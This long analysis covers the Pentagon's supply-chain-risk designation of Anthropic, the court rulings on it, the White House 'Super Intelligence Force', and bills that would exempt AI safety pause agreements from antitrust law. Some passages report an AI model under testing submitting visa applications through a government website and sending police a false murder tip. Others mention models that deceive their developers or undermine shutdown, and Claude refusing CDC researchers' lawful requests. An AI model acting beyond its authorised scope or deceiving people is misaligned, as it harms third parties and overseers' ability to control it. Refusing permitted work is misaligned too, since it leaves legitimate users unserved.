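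Michael, who has since taken a post on the Super Intelligence Force, wrote the analysis afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown because the company was increasingly hostile in the press. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next day Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract the two sides were still negotiating: "I think we are very close here."

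In 1981 the Defense Department relied on AT&T for almost everything it said about the telephone network. This time officials did not check their technical claims with Anthropic before accusing it, and they wrongly claimed that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. Once Anthropic delivers a Claude model, the model does not change and the company cannot access it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before anyone uses it. The government dropped that claim in court and argued instead that a future version might arrive with hidden faults. Lin concluded that Anthropic could readily have corrected the mistake if officials had told it their reasons first.

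### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had made two designations under separate statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On March 9 it sued in San Francisco over the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The same day, it asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

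When Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, she noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond. She also found that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered a milder measure, though he had asserted that none would work. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

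The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the second designation during the war with Iran, weighing harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of Section 3252 but read the 2018 law as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk, whether or not the supplier meant harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought both laws required malice.

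The majority relied on fairly thin evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had reportedly said that a possible operation would break its terms. But the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send altered updates. Any company that trains a model for the military could do the same.

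Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have answered the petition by early December. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling bars the other designation and the wider bans.

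Neither side has softened its position. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Both uses are much broader than the autonomous weapons Anthropic had insisted on ruling out in the negotiations.

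### Safe from the model, or safe to rely on

Both sides said they were protecting safety, by which Anthropic meant preventing a model from doing harm and the Pentagon meant having a supplier whose product works when soldiers depend on it. The Pentagon's concern is legitimate, since people can die if software refuses an order in battle.

The two meanings often call for the same measures. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model, it gains a dangerous tool and can study the software the American military uses. Lawfare, a website on national security law, traces Section 3252 to a similar threat, malware that a foreign service got into the Pentagon's classified networks on a USB drive. A Pentagon certifier would have good reason to approve an agreement among AI companies to protect models from theft or warn one another of hostile users, and it would probably know more about these threats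 than an antitrust agency.

| Measure by a laboratory | Effect on harm by a model | Effect on the military's supply |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding models against theft | Keeps them from criminals and hostile states | Protects software that soldiers use |
| Reporting hostile users to rivals | Makes misuse harder | Exposes enemy methods |
| Testing models before use | Finds dangerous abilities | Finds faults and tampering |
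| Training models to refuse some requests | Blocks some misuse | May fail a user with a lawful task |
| Holding a model back from release | Limits who gets a dangerous ability | Denies the military a tool it may want |
| Pausing with rivals | Gives time to build defenses | Delays upgrades from several suppliers at once |

The two sides agreed that Claude was unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable". Amodei had been saying much the same since the winter. He concluded that the military should not let Claude decide whom to kill, while Katsas concluded that it could reasonably refuse to buy Claude. Both conclusions may be right.

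The difference in meaning also helps to explain Hegseth's two threats. Lin thought it inconsistent to call a company essential one day and a danger a few days later. That is right if the danger is sabotage, because nobody forces a suspected saboteur to supply more software. But the threats are consistent if the danger is an unreliable supplier, because the more a customer needs a product, the more harm a supplier can do by refusing to provide it.

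Safety as harm prevention conflicts with safety as national security over refusals, release limits and pauses. A model that refuses a request about dangerous viruses passes a harm-prevention test, but the D.C. Circuit counted a refusal to answer disease researchers as evidence of a national security risk. The ruling concerned software the Pentagon already had, so it does not establish that a laboratory becomes a supply chain risk by agreeing with rivals to delay its next model. But the court did not require bad intent, and a Secretary who disliked a pause could at least try to argue that such an agreement creates that risk.

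### The Pentagon as both customer and certifier

Hegseth could do without Anthropic because he had other suppliers. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. If the leading laboratories had all adopted Anthropic's two limits, he would have had few or no frontier suppliers that didn't impose them.

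The Pentagon would call such an agreement a boycott, with some justification. Antitrust law protects customers from suppliers who set their terms together, and that protection covers the military too. A certifier should weigh the Pentagon's complaint against the gain in safety. If the Pentagon were the certifier, it would be ruling on its own complaint, and after its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, laboratories would have little doubt that it would rule in its own favor.

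A pause agreement would create a different temptation for the Pentagon as certifier. It could approve a 90-day delay on public release on condition that the laboratories give the model to the military in the meantime. This exemption might be sensible if the danger were that criminals would use the model to break into hospitals, since the military can keep the model from them and use it to find weaknesses first. The exemption would defeat the purpose of the pause if the model itself were dangerous, for example because it acted outside its instructions. The certifier would have to decide which kind of danger it faced, and a department that wanted the model would have a motive to see only the first kind.

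The Pentagon also has powers over the laboratories that have nothing to do with certification. It awards their contracts, one of its agencies grants their facility clearances, and Hegseth has shown that he will use supply chain law against them. Lin distinguished these measures from a buyer's ordinary decision to end a contract, calling them an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power" because officials also meant to deter other companies.

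The dispute bears on how voluntary a safety agreement would be. A laboratory might join an agreement it thought unwise, or stay silent about a safeguard the Pentagon disliked, to protect its other business. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, raised the second possibility in an October brief supporting Anthropic. They wrote that no company can keep its safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They were backing one side of a lawsuit, and the eight companies that supply the classified systems may agree with the Pentagon. But it is hard to tell whether a company agrees or is being cautious when it depends on the same officials for contracts and clearances.

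Laboratories would probably hesitate to cheat on a pause if the Secretary could punish them, so defenders of a Pentagon certifier could argue that this power would be useful. But a certifier needs penalties tied to the agreement's terms, and the penalties of February 2026 followed a contract dispute.

### An intelligence agency, or an office that buys nothing

If only the Pentagon's buyers have a conflict of interest, an intelligence agency or a separate office could perhaps certify agreements without one. The NSA is a poor candidate because it is part of the Pentagon and its director answers to Hegseth. News outlets reported in April that the NSA was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court. This suggests that the agency's technical staff judged the model on its merits, but it also means that the NSA wanted the product and so may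 have the same conflict.

The CIA is outside the Pentagon, so Hegseth does not control its contracts. But intelligence agencies were using Claude as early as the military was, and one of Anthropic's two limits concerned surveillance. These agencies would be more neutral than Hegseth about battlefield software, but less neutral about an agreement restricting how models analyze intercepted messages.

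A Pentagon office that buys nothing would be a better choice, and the department's rules already provided for a similar separation. Before the Secretary designates a supplier under Section 3252, the rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, who would not normally be negotiating the contract. But when the Secretary moved in a hurry against Anthropic, the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Michael testified that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after the department reorganized in 2025. Nobody had amended the rule, however, and Lin found that the department had broken it.

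Moving certification to a civilian department would not remove the pressure entirely. The President's order of February 27 applied to all agencies, and the Treasury Department and others obeyed within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, whose experts had helped Anthropic detect dangerous nuclear conversations, sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether these covered that project, but a dispute over military contracts had affected the agency best placed to judge a nuclear danger. A civilian certifier would be just as exposed to an order from the President, but it would have less need of the models itself and no operations that a pause could disrupt.

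Congress could protect a Pentagon office better than a departmental rule does. It did something similar in 1983, when it created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to judge whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The Senate confirms the director, who is independent of the offices that buy the weapons and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. The director's findings have often embarrassed the Pentagon. But the Secretary still controls the office's staff, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut by about half.

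## The Super Intelligence Force and the 2026 bills in Congress

In October 2026, Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic, took on a second role as one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. This task force coordinates federal policy on AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, chairs the Force, and the FTC chairman is another of its leaders. The Force has no power to approve safety agreements, although its access to secret evidence and the presence of an antitrust enforcer make it look like an obvious certifier. Two proposals in Congress would protect companies without any certifier, and one of them clearly covers a pause.

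### The White House accord

The Force followed from a voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they promised strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to do this work, an independent committee to oversee the teams, and cooperation with independent outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

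Each company can keep these four commitments by itself, so they raise no antitrust problem. But the executives also pledged to meet regularly to set best practices for the industry, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. If they agree there on a common way to test models, that would be a fairly harmless safety agreement, which a court would probably judge by the rule of reason. If they agree on how long to hold back a model, that would be a pause agreement, and the President's signature on the accord would not protect them from antitrust liability.

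The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices pointed out that federal officials had known about their buying programs. The Court answered that officials could not confer immunity by tacitly approving a scheme, because Congress had specified how companies were to obtain immunity. Section 708 now provides such a procedure, and the accord did not go through it.

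### The Force's leaders and charter

Trump announced the Force on October 4 and told it to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Jay Clayton, the chair, had become Director of National Intelligence only on August 3. He is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Besides Michael, the vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that Kupor was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary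 Scott Bessent are also members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a member and lists David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, as outside participants. None of the four leaders comes from the Justice Department, although Section 708 requires the Attorney General to approve every agreement.

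Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on October 15. That started a 120-day window, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so the window closes on February 12, 2027. By then the Force must give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their safeguards.

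The Force itself may last only 120 days, the same period it has to deliver its report. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the White House's summary of the first meeting described the group as established for 120 days. If nobody extends it, a Force that approved a 90-day pause in December would no longer exist when the companies were due to resume work.

At the October 15 meeting, the Force set up three committees, led by Michael (reporting and response), Kupor (critical infrastructure) and Ferguson (law enforcement and responsibility). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Sacks will lead a risk study by the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". None of the committees deals with agreements between laboratories, and the members did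 not discuss any new laws or rules.

### The reporting system for incidents

On October 9, before the Force had a charter, its leaders declared that AI companies must report security incidents and repair the damage, and called the process "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, explain what prompted this. Anthropic had told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

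The statement mentioned no penalty. The leaders based their authority on the government's duty to protect the country and its "memorandum of understanding" with the laboratories, presumably the accord. That is a weak basis for a mandate, because the accord is voluntary and incident reporting is not among the four commitments that iDNES.cz lists. Only six companies signed it, yet the leaders addressed the whole industry. Eight days later the Force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would take action against any wrongdoing.

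Michael's task is to design the system through which laboratories warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. A certifier could use these reports to see which dangers recur and how quickly each laboratory discloses them. But Anthropic would be reporting to an official who still calls it a supply chain risk. Michael has also vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. That threat might lead laboratories to report sooner, or to have lawyers write more guarded reports.

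### From November to early December

On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own AI task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the memorandum behind it, dated October 13. The new group is the department's main point of contact with the Force, organizes criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and advises on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Stanley Woodward, who had invited laboratories to bring him their antitrust concerns, leads it with Stephen Weiss, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Force therefore deals with someone who has run the Antitrust Division. However, the memorandum does not include approving agreements among the group's six tasks.

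The White House may also be gaining more control over model testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could make the center's results easier for the Force to obtain, but less credible as independent evidence.

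The Force's December 3 meeting with the accord's signatories produced the first dates for carrying it out. By December 31, the companies are to have internal teams and outside auditors to monitor model safety. They will also announce how they plan to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for these controls, and CNA reports that each aims to have had an independent board committee review its compliance by then. Both dates fall before the Force's own deadline, so its report to Trump could cover whether the companies had met them. The Force does not appear to have published its reporting system or the risk study by early December.

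### What the Force can and cannot do

The Force can question laboratories, collect information from agencies and make recommendations to the President. Its leaders also have the powers of their own offices. Clayton sets priorities for the intelligence agencies, Ferguson runs an agency that can investigate companies, and Michael influences what the Pentagon buys.

The Force cannot license a model or order a laboratory to delay one, and Trump's June order on testing does not give it either power. The published accounts of its charter and meetings describe no power to certify an agreement or protect companies from an antitrust suit.

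Trump could make Clayton, whom the Senate has confirmed, a sponsor under Section 708 without a new law. Clayton would act as Director of National Intelligence, not as chair of the Force, and the Attorney General would still have to approve each agreement. Clayton would first need procedural rules, and if the process moved as slowly as the nuclear fuel agreement did, the Force's 120 days would run out long before he had an agreement to approve.

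### An intelligence chief and an antitrust enforcer as certifiers

If Congress gave the Force the power to approve safety agreements, Clayton's position as Director of National Intelligence would solve part of the evidence problem. He has a legal right to the intelligence that the NSA and the CIA collect, while a civilian certifier might have to persuade those agencies that it needed to know a secret. He would still depend on the Energy Department for nuclear tests. He also oversees agencies that use the models, so he might be reluctant to approve an agreement that limited the models' use in intelligence work.

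Ferguson would bring the knowledge of competition that the Pentagon lacked in the AT&T case, but his two jobs would conflict. On the Force he would help approve agreements, not just advise on them, and his agency might later have to investigate the same companies for going beyond the terms. Attorney General Brownell put his own department in that position when he cleared the Iranian oil consortium. Ferguson's influence is also uncertain, because the other three leaders have no duty to enforce antitrust law and the Force has not explained how it settles disagreements. If the majority decides, the other three could outvote Ferguson, who suspects that companies asking for an exemption are "moat-digging".

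The public might see very little of the Force's records. The Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies, and courts do not count a White House body as an agency if it only advises and assists the President. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act did not cover a Reagan-era task force on regulation. The Vice President chaired that task force and cabinet members sat on it, but it had no substantial authority of its own. The Force in its present form looks much the same, so its papers would probably be presidential records, which the public generally cannot request until five years after the President leaves office. Anyone could still ask the FTC, the Pentagon or Clayton's office for copies in their own files, subject to the usual exemptions.

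A power to certify could change this, since a body that decides whether companies may cooperate does more than advise. Courts might treat it as an agency and let people request its files, though classified and commercial material would stay exempt. Open meetings are less likely, because the law on advisory committees exempts groups made up entirely of federal employees. In a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, the same court held that a group keeps this exemption even if outsiders attend without a vote. Sacks and Rice may well be such outsiders. Unless Congress added duties like those in Section 708, the Force would not have to publish its reasons or send Congress a copy of an agreement.

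### Clayton's views on pausing and on existing law

In a CNBC interview on September 30, before Trump appointed him to the Force, Clayton rejected pausing the development of more advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable. He called super intelligence "a national security issue" and argued that the United States would be unwise to back away while other countries went ahead. He later told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

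His argument is strongest against a long halt that foreign laboratories would not observe. It is weaker against a 90-day delay in releasing one kind of model, because laboratories could continue their research while the government studied the model. Clayton might approve such a delay on the right evidence, but laboratories would hesitate to spend months drafting a pause agreement for a certifier who had publicly rejected pausing. He would probably be more open to agreements to share incident reports or test models in the same way, which fit the system Michael is designing.

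Clayton also thinks that existing law can deal with the harms of AI, and he pointed to consumer protection law, product liability law and the Justice Department. MeriTalk reported that he said of AI systems that hack websites on October 17, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Liability works well when a harm has an identifiable victim and the company can afford to pay, as with the visa applications. It offers less protection against an attack so destructive that no company could compensate the victims. It also doesn't help rivals who want to prevent the harm together, because the Sherman Act applies to their agreement.

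Clayton's comparisons support stronger rules than he has proposed. He told CNBC that the government had promoted both aviation and safety, and that the SEC under him had promoted both investment and investor protection. But airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the government certifies its design, and companies generally have to register securities with the SEC before selling them to the public.

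### The Latta amendment and the Schiff bill

Two 2026 proposals in Congress provide that certain conduct "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of the antitrust laws". The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is dated June 18. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered it as an addition to a larger bill. In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the second, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*.

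| Subject | Section 708 | Schiff bill | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct | Developing and carrying out an approved agreement | Sharing information on risks; agreeing to delay or limit AI | Sharing information on risks; sharing it to coordinate a delay or limit |
| Before companies act | Approval by sponsor and Attorney General | Notice of a delay to the head of the Antitrust Division | Notice of a delay to the Attorney General and the FTC |
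| Companies must prove | Approval and compliance | Good faith and an exclusive safety purpose | Good faith and an exclusive safety purpose |
| Who may intervene later | Sponsor or Attorney General | Attorney General, through a court | Attorney General or FTC, through a court |
| Public record | Attorney General's finding, and the agreement unless exempt | None required | None required |

Both texts use the definition of antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That definition includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal ones, so state attorneys general could not easily get around the exemption. Companies could still face claims under consumer protection laws, as they may under Section 708.

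Both define a security risk as the "potential" for AI to do at least one of six things:

- Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- Disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause its operators to lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
- Substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down the AI itself.
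- Improve AI without human help in a way that risks such harms.
- Fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or be developed by them, in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- Be open to theft, tampering or distillation that either risks such harms or benefits one of those countries.

The definitions differ slightly. For self-improving AI, Schiff's bill requires a "substantial" risk of harm, while Latta's amendment requires a "reasonable" one. Latta's amendment also counts damage to national economic security when infrastructure fails. The word "potential" matters more than these differences, because almost any frontier model has some potential to help with a cyberattack. Neither text requires a capability finding, so the companies could rely on their own opinion until someone challenged it.

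### Whether either proposal covers a pause

Schiff's U.S. Senate bill explicitly covers a pause. It would let rivals "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce these risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. They could jointly halt training as well as delay release.

Latta's amendment is less clear. It lets rivals "provide or exchange information or assistance for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies" to delay or limit AI. Read literally, that protects the discussions, not the delay itself. But the companies must give notice of a "proposed coordinated delay", and some courts might conclude that the delay is protected too, since it would be odd to make companies report a plan they could not lawfully carry out. However, the House text allows injunctions only against exchanges of information or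 assistance, which supports the narrow reading, and the Supreme Court has long told judges to read antitrust exemptions narrowly. A cautious general counsel would not sign a pause agreement that depended on the amendment.

Both proposals also prohibit using the protection for information sharing as cover for price fixing, dividing markets, boycotts, or exchanging prices and costs. These prohibitions do not apply to the clauses on delays, presumably because a joint delay can look like a boycott. The main limit on a pause is therefore the exclusive-purpose requirement, under which companies would have to prove that no more than an insubstantial part of the conduct served any other purpose. That could be hard for a laboratory that was behind its rivals and gained time to catch up. Section 708 is less demanding here because it no longer requires companies to prove their good faith.

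### Notice first, review later

Under either proposal, companies could begin a pause as soon as they had described the risk and the planned restriction in writing, without waiting for a reply. In an emergency, this is an advantage over Section 708, which could take months. But nobody outside the participating companies would have examined the danger, or considered whether a narrower agreement would be enough, before the model left the market. The government would also have to withhold the notice from the public, so a customer might not learn that an agreement existed. Neither proposal requires that Congress receive a copy.

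Under Schiff's bill, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption does not protect the agreement from such an order if the companies fail to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that the agreement is likely to increase the overall danger from AI. For example, he might argue that a pause would help a Chinese laboratory take the lead. Proving this could require secret intelligence about that laboratory, so classified evidence might enter the case even if no security agency acts as certifier.

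Latta's amendment lets the Attorney General or the FTC seek an injunction after determining that the companies are not acting in good faith or are "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". This gives the enforcers a broader test based on competition, which Ferguson's FTC could use without the Justice Department's agreement. The determination also removes the exemption. The amendment does not specify whether companies would keep protection for what they had already done, as they do when an official ends an agreement under Section 708. If the FTC came to oppose a pause only in the pause's final week, a court might therefore let customers sue for the whole period.

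Neither proposal has become law. The House does not appear to have adopted Latta's amendment, and no Senate committee appears to have acted on Schiff's bill by early December. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The sponsors could reintroduce their proposals in the next Congress, which Engadget reports will have Democratic majorities. Democrats have criticized the Force. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity.

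## An AI pause agreement taken through three forms of certification

Under the Schiff and Latta proposals, companies could begin a pause before anyone outside had examined the danger. A certifier would examine it first, but how well depends on who the certifier is and how much others can see. No agency is known to have certified an agreement between AI companies, so the following example, including its companies and test scores, is invented.

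### The invented agreement

Arden, Brook and Calder are frontier laboratories whose staff include people with security clearances. The NSA tests an unreleased Arden model and finds that it can take over control systems that American power companies use. The agency also knows from a secret source that a foreign intelligence service is looking for the weakness the model exploits, and the NSA classifies the whole finding.

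If a model scores above 60 percent on the NSA's test, the three laboratories agree to withhold it for up to 90 days while the power companies repair their systems. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks Amodei's proposal could take a similar form, in which a model that shows a dangerous ability has to meet set conditions before its developer continues. Calder also rents out computers, and the agreement forbids all three laboratories from hosting anyone else's model that scores above the threshold. It lets them keep supplying withheld models to the military and intelligence agencies.

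Dunmore is a smaller laboratory whose AI tools find weaknesses in its customers' own networks. It has no staff with security clearances, took no part in the talks, and runs its models on Calder's computers. Arden's dangerous model scored 82 percent on the test. The strongest model that Arden, Brook or Calder already sells scores 57, and Dunmore's new one scores 64. The threshold therefore blocks Dunmore's new product but nothing its larger rivals already sell. A threshold of 75 would also have stopped Arden's model.

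The agreement could fail in other ways. The finding might be mistaken, perhaps because the testers left a default password on one machine and the model would otherwise have scored 45. The military exception might be unsafe if the model also attacked computers outside the exercise, since it could do the same when working for any customer. Subscribers might also sue the three companies for holding back a product they had paid to use.

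### Whether Section 708 covers withholding a product

Until 2009, Section 708 required voluntary agreements to help defend the country "through the development of preparedness programs and the expansion of productive capacity and supply", according to the notes in the U.S. Code. The hypothetical agreement might count as preparedness, since the power companies would use the time to repair their systems. But it would not expand anyone's capacity, and the old text joined the two aims with "and". Today an agreement only has to help the national defense.

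The Defense Production Act defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space. It also includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", which extends to computer systems whose loss would seriously damage security, the economy or public health. An agreement that gives power companies 90 days to close a dangerous gap protects critical infrastructure in a fairly ordinary sense.

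A judge might still reject this reading. The section's heading still refers to "expansion of production capacity and supply", and judges can use a heading to interpret unclear text, though not to override clear text. The oil, pandemic and nuclear fuel agreements were all meant to increase supplies to the people who needed them. Judges also read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and one could doubt that Congress meant to let rivals withhold products when it only deleted a phrase about production. An official's view would not settle the question, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. The companies would probably get an answer only after a customer sued them.

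Section 708 probably covers the hypothetical agreement, because the pause protects something listed in the definition. A pause on a model that might help terrorists make a biological weapon could qualify as homeland security. The argument is much weaker for a model that deceives its developers but has not threatened anything in particular, which is the kind of model many supporters of a pause worry about most.

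Membership is a separate difficulty, because the participants must be "reasonably representative of the appropriate industry or segment of such industry". The three laboratories could define their segment as companies whose models reach the threshold, but Dunmore's model reaches it too. Three of the four companies may be enough by number. But all three have cleared staff and existing products that score below the threshold, and the agreement hurts Dunmore most. A plaintiff could argue years later that the three had lost their antitrust defense because the membership was unrepresentative. The sponsor could avoid much of this risk by admitting Dunmore on terms that Dunmore could read without a clearance.

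### The subscribers' class action of September 2026

A certified pause would have to survive a suit like the one filed on September 18, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind these services on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. The subscribers say the companies made most of their agreement on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

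*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also trace the coordination to a July statement signed by senior employees of several laboratories. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. This is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because the Supreme Court has long allowed competitors to petition the government together. The posts of September 12 are better evidence, but praising a rival's essay is far from promising to delay a product. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because similar behavior alone is not enough. The subscribers would also have to estimate how good their chatbots would have become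 without the alleged agreement.

According to *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026), the subscribers object to rivals taking a "shortcut" around antitrust law by restraining themselves collectively. They accept that each company may slow its own work, and they do not oppose the companies' requests for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, warns against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements". A certified agreement would answer part of that objection because a public official would have approved it, but it would answer less of it if the public could not see what the official had approved or why.

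SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and invoked arbitration, and the subscribers opposed both moves on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16 a judge had refused to separate the company from the suit (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided whether the complaint is strong enough to proceed. Arbitration matters beyond this case because a court may never examine a pause if AI companies can send their customers' claims to private arbitrators one at a time.

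Unlike the subscribers, some plaintiffs want AI development to stop. On November 12, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a California state court to use the state's unfair competition law to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Approval under Section 708 would not protect Arden from a claim that its models endanger the public, and a published finding of danger would help such plaintiffs. The laboratories therefore have a reason unrelated to national security to want the finding kept secret.

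### A security agency certifies alone

Congress would have to pass a new law to let a defense or intelligence agency certify agreements alone. Even when Section 708 had few safeguards, before 1975, the sponsor needed the Attorney General's consent. If Congress gave the power to the Defense Secretary, the NSA would send him its finding, and he would decide whether a pause was necessary and sign the approval. His department would hold both the evidence and the power to decide, so the process might take a few days. None of Section 708's notice periods would apply unless Congress copied them into the new law. By contrast, the nuclear fuel consortium waited 203 days from the President's order to the Attorney General's approval of its agreement. A delay of months would matter a great deal if a foreign intelligence service were looking for the same weakness in the power grid.

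The public might notice only that a product was not released. Dunmore would learn of the agreement when Calder refused to host its model, and Calder might not be allowed to explain why. Dunmore could sue the Secretary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. A judge could read the record in private, but might well defer to the Secretary, as the D.C. Circuit did when it upheld his designation of Anthropic.

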